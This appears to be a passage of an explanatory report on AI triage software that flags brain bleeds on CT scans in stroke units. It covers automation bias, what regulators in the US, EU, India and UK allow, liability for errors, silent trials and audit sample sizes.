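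The effect was smaller in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, in which participants interpreted X-rays before seeing any AI feedback. Their accuracy fell by 4.8 percentage points when the AI was wrong (9.6 points among students) and rose by 13.4 points when it was right. The three experiments differ too much to prove that reading first reduces the bias, but a doctor who has already written down an answer can compare it with the alert.

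Clinicians can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a correct alert. The Japanese program flagged all 50 scans with bleeding, so the radiographers overruled a correct alert each of the seven times they missed a bleed while using it. In the UK, qER alone found a larger share of bleeds than emergency clinicians did with its help, so the clinicians must have rejected at least about 50 of the roughly 1,000 correct bleeding alerts they saw in total. They also rejected more than half of the false alerts.

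Frequent false alarms make this mistake more likely, a problem known as alert fatigue. Reader studies are poorly suited to measuring it because participants must look at every scan and record an answer, while a busy doctor can leave a phone notification unopened. Study scans also contain more abnormalities than usual, so most alerts are correct. In the UK study, 82% of qER's bleeding alerts were right. If only 5% of patients had bleeding, as in some emergency departments, about four in five alerts would be wrong at the same sensitivity and specificity, and doctors might soon stop opening them.

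The risk also depends on the kind of finding. At Tezpur, about one in 25 bleeding alerts was false, compared with four in ten infarct alerts. If both make the same sound on the phone, doctors who get many false infarct alerts may start to ignore the more reliable bleeding alerts too. A hospital could give bleeding alerts their own sound and show infarcts only in the report.

### Four combinations of doctor and software

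A fixed rule for bleeding can limit both kinds of mistake. The doctor reads the scan, records whether there is blood and only then opens the software's result. There are four possible combinations:

| Doctor | Software | Safest next step | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeding | Bleeding | Give no thrombolysis or antiplatelet drug, start care for bleeding and ask for an urgent radiology report | Bleeding is very likely, and the report helps show whether the patient needs a neurosurgeon |
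| Bleeding | No finding | Withhold thrombolysis and call a radiologist at once | Software often misses small, thin and old bleeds |
| No bleeding | Bleeding | Withhold thrombolysis, look again at the marked slices and call a radiologist at once | The software finds many bleeds that non-specialists miss, and they sometimes dismiss correct alerts |
| No bleeding | No finding | If the patient is eligible for thrombolysis, have a radiologist or stroke neurologist check the scan while staff prepare the drug; otherwise wait for the routine report | Both may have missed the same bleed, and this patient is about to receive the drug |

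Tezpur's doctors already asked a radiologist to settle disagreements, and the UK results show why doctors should not settle them alone. With qER's help, the emergency clinicians missed 10.6% of bleeds. If they had called a radiologist about every alert, they would have missed at most the 5.6% that qER missed. But at least 19% of patients without bleeding would have had to wait for a radiologist before thrombolysis, compared with the 8% whom the clinicians wrongly thought were bleeding.

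The value of a lone alert depends on who else has read the scan. The next table compares the 2,153 patients in Geneva, where radiology trainees read the scans without seeing Aidoc's results, with an estimate for 1,000 patients in a stroke unit like Tezpur's. The Geneva counts are calculated from the misses and false alarms that Pedrini and colleagues report. The estimate uses qER's accuracy at Tezpur and a doctor who, similar to the UK emergency clinicians, finds 80% of bleeds and raises false alarms on 7% of other scans. It also assumes the doctor and the software miss the same bleeds three times as often as chance would predict, as in Geneva and Stockholm.

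| Who sees bleeding | Geneva: bleeding | Geneva: no bleeding | Stroke unit: bleeding | Stroke unit: no bleeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 272 | 0 to 8 | 325 | 0 |
| Doctor only | 47 | 0 to 8 | 19 | 38 |
| Software only | 6 | 93 to 101 | 58 | 6 |
| Neither | 6 | About 1,717 | 28 | 526 |

In Geneva, when only the software flagged bleeding, it was right about one time in 17. A radiology trainee at that university hospital could reasonably learn to distrust such alerts. In the estimated stroke unit, they would be right nine times in ten, because the doctor misses more bleeds and more of the patients have one. Even with the much higher false-alarm rate from the UK study, they would be right about one time in three. Distrusting these alerts could therefore be dangerous in a rural hospital.

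When the doctor suspects a bleed but the software finds nothing, the doctor would be right one time in three in the stroke unit, compared with at least 85% of the time in Geneva. Even at one in three, the risk of a bleed is far too high to give thrombolysis on the basis of the software's negative result.

### When neither sees a bleed

A hospital short of radiologists may want to call one only when the doctor and the software disagree. In the stroke unit used for these estimates, this would mean 121 calls per 1,000 patients and would catch 77 bleeds that either the doctor or the software had missed. It would not catch the 28 bleeds that both had missed, and one in 20 of the patients whom both cleared would have a bleed.

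Patients can go straight to thrombolysis when neither the clinician nor the AI detects blood on the scan. If either one reports possible blood, the drug is put on hold. A rule that sends scans to a radiologist only when the two readings disagree therefore never sends the scans of patients who are about to receive the drug.

Automation bias makes the problem worse. A doctor who notices a faint white line may see "no finding" on the phone and decide that the line is normal. The doctor then no longer disagrees with the AI, so nobody calls. If this happened with all 19 bleeds that only the doctor would have seen, the number missed by both the doctor and the AI would rise from 28 to 47.

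Checking every cleared scan urgently would be a lot of work, but many of the patients arrive too late for thrombolysis or have symptoms too mild to need it. For the rest, the remote reader only has to check for blood before treatment and can write the full report later. This causes no delay if the reader replies while staff are weighing the patient, checking eligibility and preparing the drug.

An hour's wait, however, would lower the odds of walking independently at discharge by about 15%, based on the rate in the American guideline. If no one can look at the scan quickly, the doctor should phone a stroke specialist, describe the patient, and decide with the specialist whether the likely benefit of treatment justifies the risk of an unseen bleed. The one-in-20 estimate may be too high for this decision, because bleeds that cause stroke symptoms are often easier to see.

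### What test readings leave out

The UK readers worked through their scans online over four weeks and spent about three minutes on each. Novak and colleagues note that this setting removes distraction and fatigue, which can make doctors less accurate. In a hospital, the same doctor may have ten other patients and families' questions to answer. The software could help more there than it did in the tests, because fatigue does not affect it. However, pressure could also make the doctor more willing to accept its result without looking at the scan.

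Readers could not examine the patient either. A doctor at the bedside knows from the symptoms which side of the brain to look at most closely, but the UK readers had only the short description on the request form. Yun and colleagues say that symptoms, examination and medical history help physicians interpret scans in ordinary practice. Doctors at the bedside may therefore find more abnormalities without AI than these studies suggest, in which case the software would help them less.

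The scans in the UK study were also cleaner than usual, because it excluded patients with earlier brain surgery, metal artefacts or significant movement, all of which can mislead qER. Agitated patients who cannot lie still are common in stroke units, and a non-specialist may find it hard to tell whether a mark on a blurred image is blood.

Finally, readers in these studies could record low confidence but could not ask anyone for help, whereas Tezpur's doctors did so when they were unsure about a critically ill patient. In practice, some of the readers' errors would therefore have been caught before they reached a patient. But a doctor who would have phoned a radiologist about a puzzling scan may decide not to after seeing "no finding" from the AI. To detect this, a hospital would have to record how often its doctors call with and without the software, and how many of the scans they did not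 call about turned out to show blood.

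## Supervising the software: rules, second readers and local audit

The US regulator clears triage software only to alert clinicians to a scan, on the assumption that a specialist will read every scan. A hospital without specialists therefore has to arrange for someone who can check the scan before treatment, and keep records that show how often the software is wrong.

### What the US clearance covers

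The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) created a category for triage and notification software in February 2018 and wrote it into the federal regulations two years later (FDA, 2020). According to the regulation's text on FindLaw, such software analyses images and notifies a chosen list of clinicians when an urgent scan is ready for review. It leaves every scan in the reading queue and does not mark any part of the original image. Usual care continues alongside it and "remains the default option for all cases".

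The FDA's *Product Classification* puts the software in class II, the middle of three risk classes. A manufacturer gets clearance by showing that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Qure.ai applied for clearance of qER on 6 April 2020 and received it on 17 June, according to the FDA record.

The study behind that clearance used 1,320 stored scans. *Real-World Evidence*, a list of FDA submissions compiled by the consultancy Innolitics, describes the study's two parts. One measured accuracy, and the other compared how soon the software sent a notification with how soon clinicians normally opened the scan. Such a study can show that an alert would have come early, but not that a doctor would have treated anyone sooner or more safely.

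The clearance is also narrower than Tezpur's use of qER. It covers bleeding, mass effect, midline shift and skull fractures, but not infarcts. The preview images are for information only, and according to the clearance text on Innolitics, notified clinicians are responsible for viewing the full scan. Tezpur's doctors also received infarct results and could open slices with the suspected abnormalities marked. A hospital should check which functions the approval in its own country covers, because one product name can refer to different sets of functions.

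Buyers in any country can use the US labelling rules as a list of questions to ask. The label must describe the intended patients and users, the training users need, the compatible scanners and scan settings, and the situations in which the software may fail. It must also give accuracy results with confidence intervals, broken down by features such as lesion type and scanner. A supplier that sells in the United States should be able to provide this document, and a hospital can check it for results on small bleeds and on its own make of scanner.

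### Use beyond the label

In April 2022 the FDA wrote to health care providers about software that detects large vessel occlusions, because information from everyday use suggested that some providers did not know what it was for. *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022) warns that the software cannot rule out a blockage and must never replace an imaging physician's reading. Relying on it for a diagnosis could lead to a missed or late diagnosis, and so to injury or death. The letter also tells providers to find out which arteries the product covers. In July 2023 the FDA added a study of real-world performance to the letter and left its advice unchanged.

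The letter covers only blocked arteries, but bleeding detectors such as qER fall under the same regulation and have the same limits on their use. In Diagnostic Imaging's *FDA Issues Advisory on Use of AI and Machine Learning*, the physician Vivek Bansal suggests that teams may rely too much on the software because they are trying to do the right thing for a patient with very little time.

Doctors in the United States may use a product outside its label, according to BioWorld's *FDA advises on intended use of software*. A doctor who gives thrombolysis because the software found no blood is therefore not breaking the FDA's rules, but the manufacturer never had to show that this use is safe.

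### The European Union and India

Rule 11 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation classifies software that informs diagnosis or treatment by the harm a wrong decision could do. The software belongs in class III if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm, in class IIb if it could seriously damage a patient's health or lead to surgery, and otherwise in class IIa. Thrombolysis can kill a patient whose haemorrhage was missed, but the class also depends on the purpose the manufacturer states, so a product sold only for reordering a queue may be in a lower class than one sold for diagnosis. In all three classes, an outside body has to assess the product before it can carry the CE mark, the sign that it meets European requirements.

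A product's regulatory class can determine whether a health service will recommend it. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS, says it added Viz to its list of usable stroke software in May 2024 because the product had by then received a high enough class of CE mark.

India's Medical Devices Rules sort devices into four classes by risk, from A (low) to D (high), and have applied to software since 2020. A US clearance or CE mark does not replace the Indian licence. An Indian hospital should ask the supplier for that licence and check the class and intended use on it, because both may differ from those in the supplier's international brochures.

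### When the doctor has to act first

The label works well where a specialist soon reads every scan. At Tezpur, a doctor who follows it and waits for the radiologist loses about 31 minutes, the difference between the median times to the AI report and the radiology report. At the rate in the American guideline, that delay lowers a thrombolysis patient's odds of walking independently at discharge by about 8%. A doctor who instead treats as soon as the software returns "no finding" is using triage software to make a diagnosis.

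The label does allow the doctor to use an alert to get the radiologist to read the scan immediately, as triage software is meant to be used. But scans without an alert, including those of nearly all patients about to receive thrombolysis, need a separate arrangement.

### What official guidance recommends

NICE's *Recommendations* allow NHS hospitals to use three products while more evidence accumulates: e-Stroke (now Brainomix 360 Stroke), RapidAI and Viz. Ten others, including qER and Aidoc, are for research only, and hospitals may not pay for them from core NHS funds. A healthcare professional must review every result, and hospitals must keep their existing procedures for reporting scans. Hospitals should also make sure colleagues at other hospitals can view the images.

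NICE restricted qER in these recommendations because it had no evidence to assess, not because the software had performed badly. NICE's *Committee discussion* explains that the committee's last search, in August 2023, found no eligible study of qER. The Tezpur paper and the British study of emergency clinicians using qER both came out later.

The committee was also cautious about the permitted products. It found no eligible study that compared professionals' readings with and without software, and could not tell whether the software itself had made treatment faster. There was too little evidence to build an economic model for decisions about thrombolysis from a plain CT. Experts warned that some patients could do worse if the software led a doctor to miss the diagnosis.

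NICE advises professionals to be cautious about changing their findings because of a software result. This advice suits radiologists, who usually read scans better than the software does. But a non-specialist who sees no blood on a scan the software has flagged should call a radiologist before giving thrombolysis.

The American Heart Association published a scientific statement in December 2025 on virtual stroke networks, which connect hospitals through video, mobile imaging and AI. In its summary, the association calls mobile and AI-enhanced imaging key to a robust network, mainly because they help doctors decide whom to transfer. The American Academy of Neurology affirmed the statement four days later, according to the academy's *Creating Virtual Stroke Networks* (2025).

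The statement itself is more guarded than the summary. *AHA Issues Scientific Statement on Virtual Stroke Networks, AI, and Telehealth* (oc1dean, 2026), a stroke blogger's repost of a news article, quotes some of the statement's warnings. According to the statement, AI platforms are for triage and do not replace a formal reading by a radiologist or clinician, and most AI tools in development for stroke are still in an untested pilot phase and not ready for wide use. That judgement does not necessarily extend to products already on sale. The statement also warns that automation bias could weaken clinicians' own diagnostic skills, and calls for testing the software in diverse populations.

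The three bodies differ on who should check the software. The FDA expects an imaging physician, the American Heart Association a radiologist or clinician, and NICE a healthcare professional working within the hospital's existing reporting procedures. An emergency doctor reading alone might satisfy the American Heart Association's wording but would not satisfy the FDA's.

### AI in the 2026 guideline

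The American Heart Association's 2026 guideline carries more weight than the statement, because it grades each recommendation. These are its main passages on remote reading and automated image analysis:

| Subject | Position in the guideline | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Teleradiology where nobody on site can interpret brain scans | Recommended | Strong |
| Automated analysis of perfusion scans to select patients for thrombolysis at 4.5 to 24 hours | Can be useful | Moderate |
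| Automated analysis of perfusion scans to select patients for thrombectomy at 6 to 24 hours | Can be useful if immediately available | Moderate |
| Detection applications used with advanced imaging | Can help teams recognise a large vessel occlusion early | Explanatory text only |
| AI in recognising and treating stroke | Needs more research on its integration and benefit | None |

None of these passages recommends software for detecting bleeding on a plain CT. The strong recommendation for teleradiology is the one relevant to a hospital like Tezpur's.

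On its web page *Closing Rural Care Gaps with Clinically Proven AI*, Viz.ai tells rural hospitals that American Heart Association guidelines recognise stroke AI as a tool for detection, triage and decision-making. The company takes this as a sign that the technology is clinically validated and suitable for broad adoption. The Prabhakaran guideline gives the claim some support, because it endorses automated perfusion analysis and mentions detection applications. But it also calls for more research on the benefit of AI, so it does not establish that benefit.

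Viz.ai may also have been thinking of an earlier American Heart Association statement, which set out "ideal foundational requirements" for stroke centres. The company's *New Requirements Establishing AI as Standard of Stroke Care* (2023) quotes Anne Alexandrov, who was presenting the statement at a conference, as saying that stroke centres at all levels must have an AI platform. Alexandrov later helped write the 2026 guideline, which does not require one in its sections on hospital capabilities, telemedicine and imaging.

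### Who checks the scan, and when

The studies of treatment times and accuracy used several arrangements for human review. They differ mainly in which errors someone can catch before the patient receives treatment:

| Arrangement | Example | Errors caught before treatment | Errors found only afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor and AI first, teleradiology report later | Tezpur | Bleeds that either the doctor or the AI sees, if the doctor then waits | Bleeds that both miss, if treatment starts before the report |
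| Radiologist reads every scan at once | Western Sweden | Most of the AI's misses and false alarms | Findings that the radiologist misses too |
| Remote specialist looks only at scans the AI flags | Possible with any alert system | False alarms | Findings that the AI misses, unless the local doctor calls |
| Remote specialist sees every patient with suspected stroke | Mayo Clinic's telestroke network | Most of the AI's misses and false alarms | Findings that the specialist misses too |

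In an estimate for a stroke unit like Tezpur's, the doctor and the software both missed 28 of 430 patients with bleeding. If radiology trainees as good as Geneva's read every scan immediately and stopped treatment whenever they or the software detected blood, they would miss only about 8.

A radiologist's report that arrives after treatment has started can still limit the harm from a missed bleed if the drug is alteplase. Staff inject a tenth of the dose and give the rest as a drip over an hour. If they start 30 minutes after the scan and the radiologist reports blood at 47 minutes, they can stop the drip with roughly a third of the dose given. A quarter of Tezpur's reports took more than 75 minutes, by which time the patient would have received over three quarters of the dose. Tenecteplase is given as a single injection, so staff cannot stop it partway. A hospital that switches to tenecteplase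 because it is easier to give therefore has a stronger reason to get the scan checked before treatment.

A specialist who is sent only the flagged scans sees the software's false alarms but none of its misses. Experts who advised NICE expected that most missed large vessel occlusions would eventually be found, for example because the symptoms persisted. By then the patient might no longer be eligible for thrombectomy. In the Mayo network, the local hospital usually called the neurologist before the scan, so a missing alert did not keep the patient from a specialist.

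A small hospital that cannot afford an immediate full report on every scan could use its teleradiology contract to require that a radiologist quickly check the scan for blood before thrombolysis. The contract should set a time limit, such as ten minutes, cover nights and weekends, and require the radiologist to answer before seeing the AI result.

### Responsibility for errors

The text of qER's US clearance and the instructions that Tezpur's doctors followed both make the clinician responsible for the decision. Legal liability varies between countries, and a court may also consider what the hospital and the manufacturer did.

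Holding the doctor solely responsible would be unfair at a hospital that provides nobody to ask. A general physician can't reliably find a 3 mm bleed that both the software and many radiologists would miss. Managers choose the product, decide whether to pay for an urgent second reading and set the rule for disagreements, so they should be responsible for failures in those arrangements. The manufacturer should be responsible if the product does not perform as labelled, and for known weaknesses that the label omits.

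A short written protocol can settle most of this in advance. It should name who gives the final reading before thrombolysis and who answers at night, and state what the doctor may do if nobody answers. Both the hospital and the teleradiology provider should sign it.

Staff also need to know where to report a serious error. In the United States, the FDA accepts voluntary reports through its MedWatch programme, and manufacturers and many hospitals have legal reporting duties. India has a similar programme, the Materiovigilance Programme of India. A bleed that the software missed is worth reporting to the manufacturer even if a radiologist caught it in time, because other hospitals may be using the same version.

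### A silent trial before launch

The FDA acknowledges in its letter that software may perform differently in practice than in the tests before approval. The American Heart Association's *Pragmatic Approaches to the Evaluation and Monitoring of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2025) recommends overseeing an AI tool before, during and after its introduction, in proportion to its risk. For a program that can influence thrombolysis, the sensible first step is a silent trial, in which the software analyses every scan but the treating doctors do not see its results.

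Staff compare each software result with the radiologist's report and ask a second radiologist to settle disagreements. They also record how long each result takes after the scan ends and which scans produce no result. The second radiologist should also read a random sample of the scans that both the software and the first radiologist called clear, because a bleed that both missed would otherwise count as a correct result for the software. A small sample provides only limited reassurance. If the second radiologist finds no blood in 100 such scans, the true share with bleeding could still be as high as 3%.

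If the software flags a bleed during the trial that both the doctor and the radiologist have overlooked, someone must act on it to keep the patient safe. The hospital could ask a staff member outside the treating team to check the alerts against the radiology reports at least daily and to call the radiologist about any mismatch.

A silent trial also provides a baseline for treatment times. A hospital that records times during the trial and in the months just after launch would have a fairer comparison than Tezpur's, whose two periods were 19 months apart.

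### How many bleeds the audit needs

The precision of a sensitivity estimate depends on the number of confirmed bleeds. Scans without bleeding do not help. The usual formula is:

number of bleeds = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the expected sensitivity, d is the acceptable margin of error and 1.96 is the value for 95% confidence. For a sensitivity near 90% and a margin of 5 percentage points, the required sample is 3.84 × 0.90 × 0.10 ÷ 0.0025, or about 138 bleeds. A hospital that confirms 25 bleeds a month would need five to six months to collect that many. Tezpur's rate was similar, with 159 bleeds in the six months of its accuracy comparison.

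If the software found 124 of the 138, its estimated sensitivity would be 90%, with a confidence interval of about 85% to 95%. (A more exact method gives 84% to 94%.) Narrower margins take much longer, especially at a small hospital:

| Margin of error | Bleeds needed | Months at 25 a month | Months at 5 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 35 | 1.4 | 7 |
| 5 points | 138 | 5.5 | 28 |
| 3 points | 384 | 15 | 77 |

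Even manufacturers' studies are not much more precise than the middle row. The US clearance study for the bleeding detector CuraRad-ICH included 213 scans with bleeding, according to Innolitics, and found a sensitivity of 90.6% (confidence interval 85.9% to 94.2%). Those scans came from many imaging facilities, so the result does not show how the product would perform on one hospital's scanner and patients.

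A hospital can find out whether the software is very poor without running it silently for six months. It could decide in advance to stop if the software misses nine or more of the first 35 bleeds, which would take about six weeks to collect at 25 a month. Software with a true sensitivity of 90% would fail this test less than 1% of the time, while software with a sensitivity of 61%, like the weakest product in the Stockholm comparison, would fail about 97% of the time. If the product passes, the hospital can launch it with an urgent second reading in place and keep counting until it reaches 138 bleeds.

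The count should separate patients with suspected stroke from those with head injuries, because the software may detect bleeds at different rates in the two groups. If half of the 25 monthly bleeds are in stroke patients, that group will take 11 months to reach 138. Small hospitals could pool their results if they use the same version of the product. Ten hospitals with five bleeds a month each would reach 138 in under three months, although a pooled figure can hide a problem with one hospital's scanner.

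### Records after launch

After launch, the hospital should log every disagreement among the doctor's own first reading, the software's and the radiologist's. Each entry should include the time of each reading, the software version, the radiologist's final answer and the treatment given. Without the doctor's first answer, nobody can tell whether the software corrected a mistake or caused one.

The log should also include every patient who received thrombolysis, even if nobody disagreed. If a later scan shows blood, a radiologist should recheck the first scan to see whether the blood was already there. These cases are too few to prove that the service is safe. At Tezpur's rate of five thrombolysis patients in three months, it would take three years to reach 60 patients. Even if none of them had an overlooked bleed, the true rate could still be 5%.

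Prabhakaran recommends that hospitals take part in a stroke registry and continuously review their quality of care. Three randomised trials found that programmes combining measures such as staff training and feedback made hospitals follow recommended care more closely. An audit might therefore improve treatment whether or not the software helps. A hospital that wants to know what the software contributes should start the feedback during the silent trial, so that feedback is the same before and after launch.

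Phone notifications are not a lasting record, so the hospital should store the software's full report for every scan, including negative ones, together with the doctor's and the radiologist's readings. It should keep copies in a second location to avoid a loss like that of Tezpur's night reports.

### Updates and outages

Manufacturers told NICE that their algorithms do not learn from the scans they analyse in hospitals. The software changes only when the manufacturer releases a new version, so a hospital can treat each version as a separate product. The hospital should ask for notice of every update and a way to test it before doctors rely on it.

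The scans from the silent trial are a convenient set for testing software updates. If the old version found 124 of the 138 bleeds and the new one finds 128, the new version may have picked up seven additional bleeds but missed three that the old one detected. A radiologist should look at those three, because a pattern, such as all three being thin subdural bleeds, would be a reason to delay the update. The set should also include scans without bleeding, since an update can raise sensitivity but cause many more false alarms. The test is also worth repeating when the hospital replaces its scanner or changes its scan settings.

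Some scans will produce no result even when the system is working. In one study that NICE considered, software failed to process 20 of 176 perfusion scans (11%) because the patient moved, the image had streaks or the contrast dye arrived poorly. Missing results were rare with plain CTs at Tezpur, but the screen should still show "not analysed" when there is no result.

A time limit prevents doctors from waiting for a result that will never come. Where the usual delay is 16 minutes, the hospital might set the limit at 20. The doctor should start reading the scan and contacting the radiologist straight away, and stop expecting a result from the software at 20 minutes. Staff could also send a stored test scan through the system at the start of each shift to find a broken connection before a patient needs the software.

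An internet failure at a hospital like Tezpur's would cut off both the software and the remote radiologist. The hospital therefore needs a printed list of telephone numbers and a second way to send images, such as a mobile data connection from a different company. If the images still cannot get through, the doctor has to rely on a telephone consultation. Staff should practise this a few times a year, including at night.
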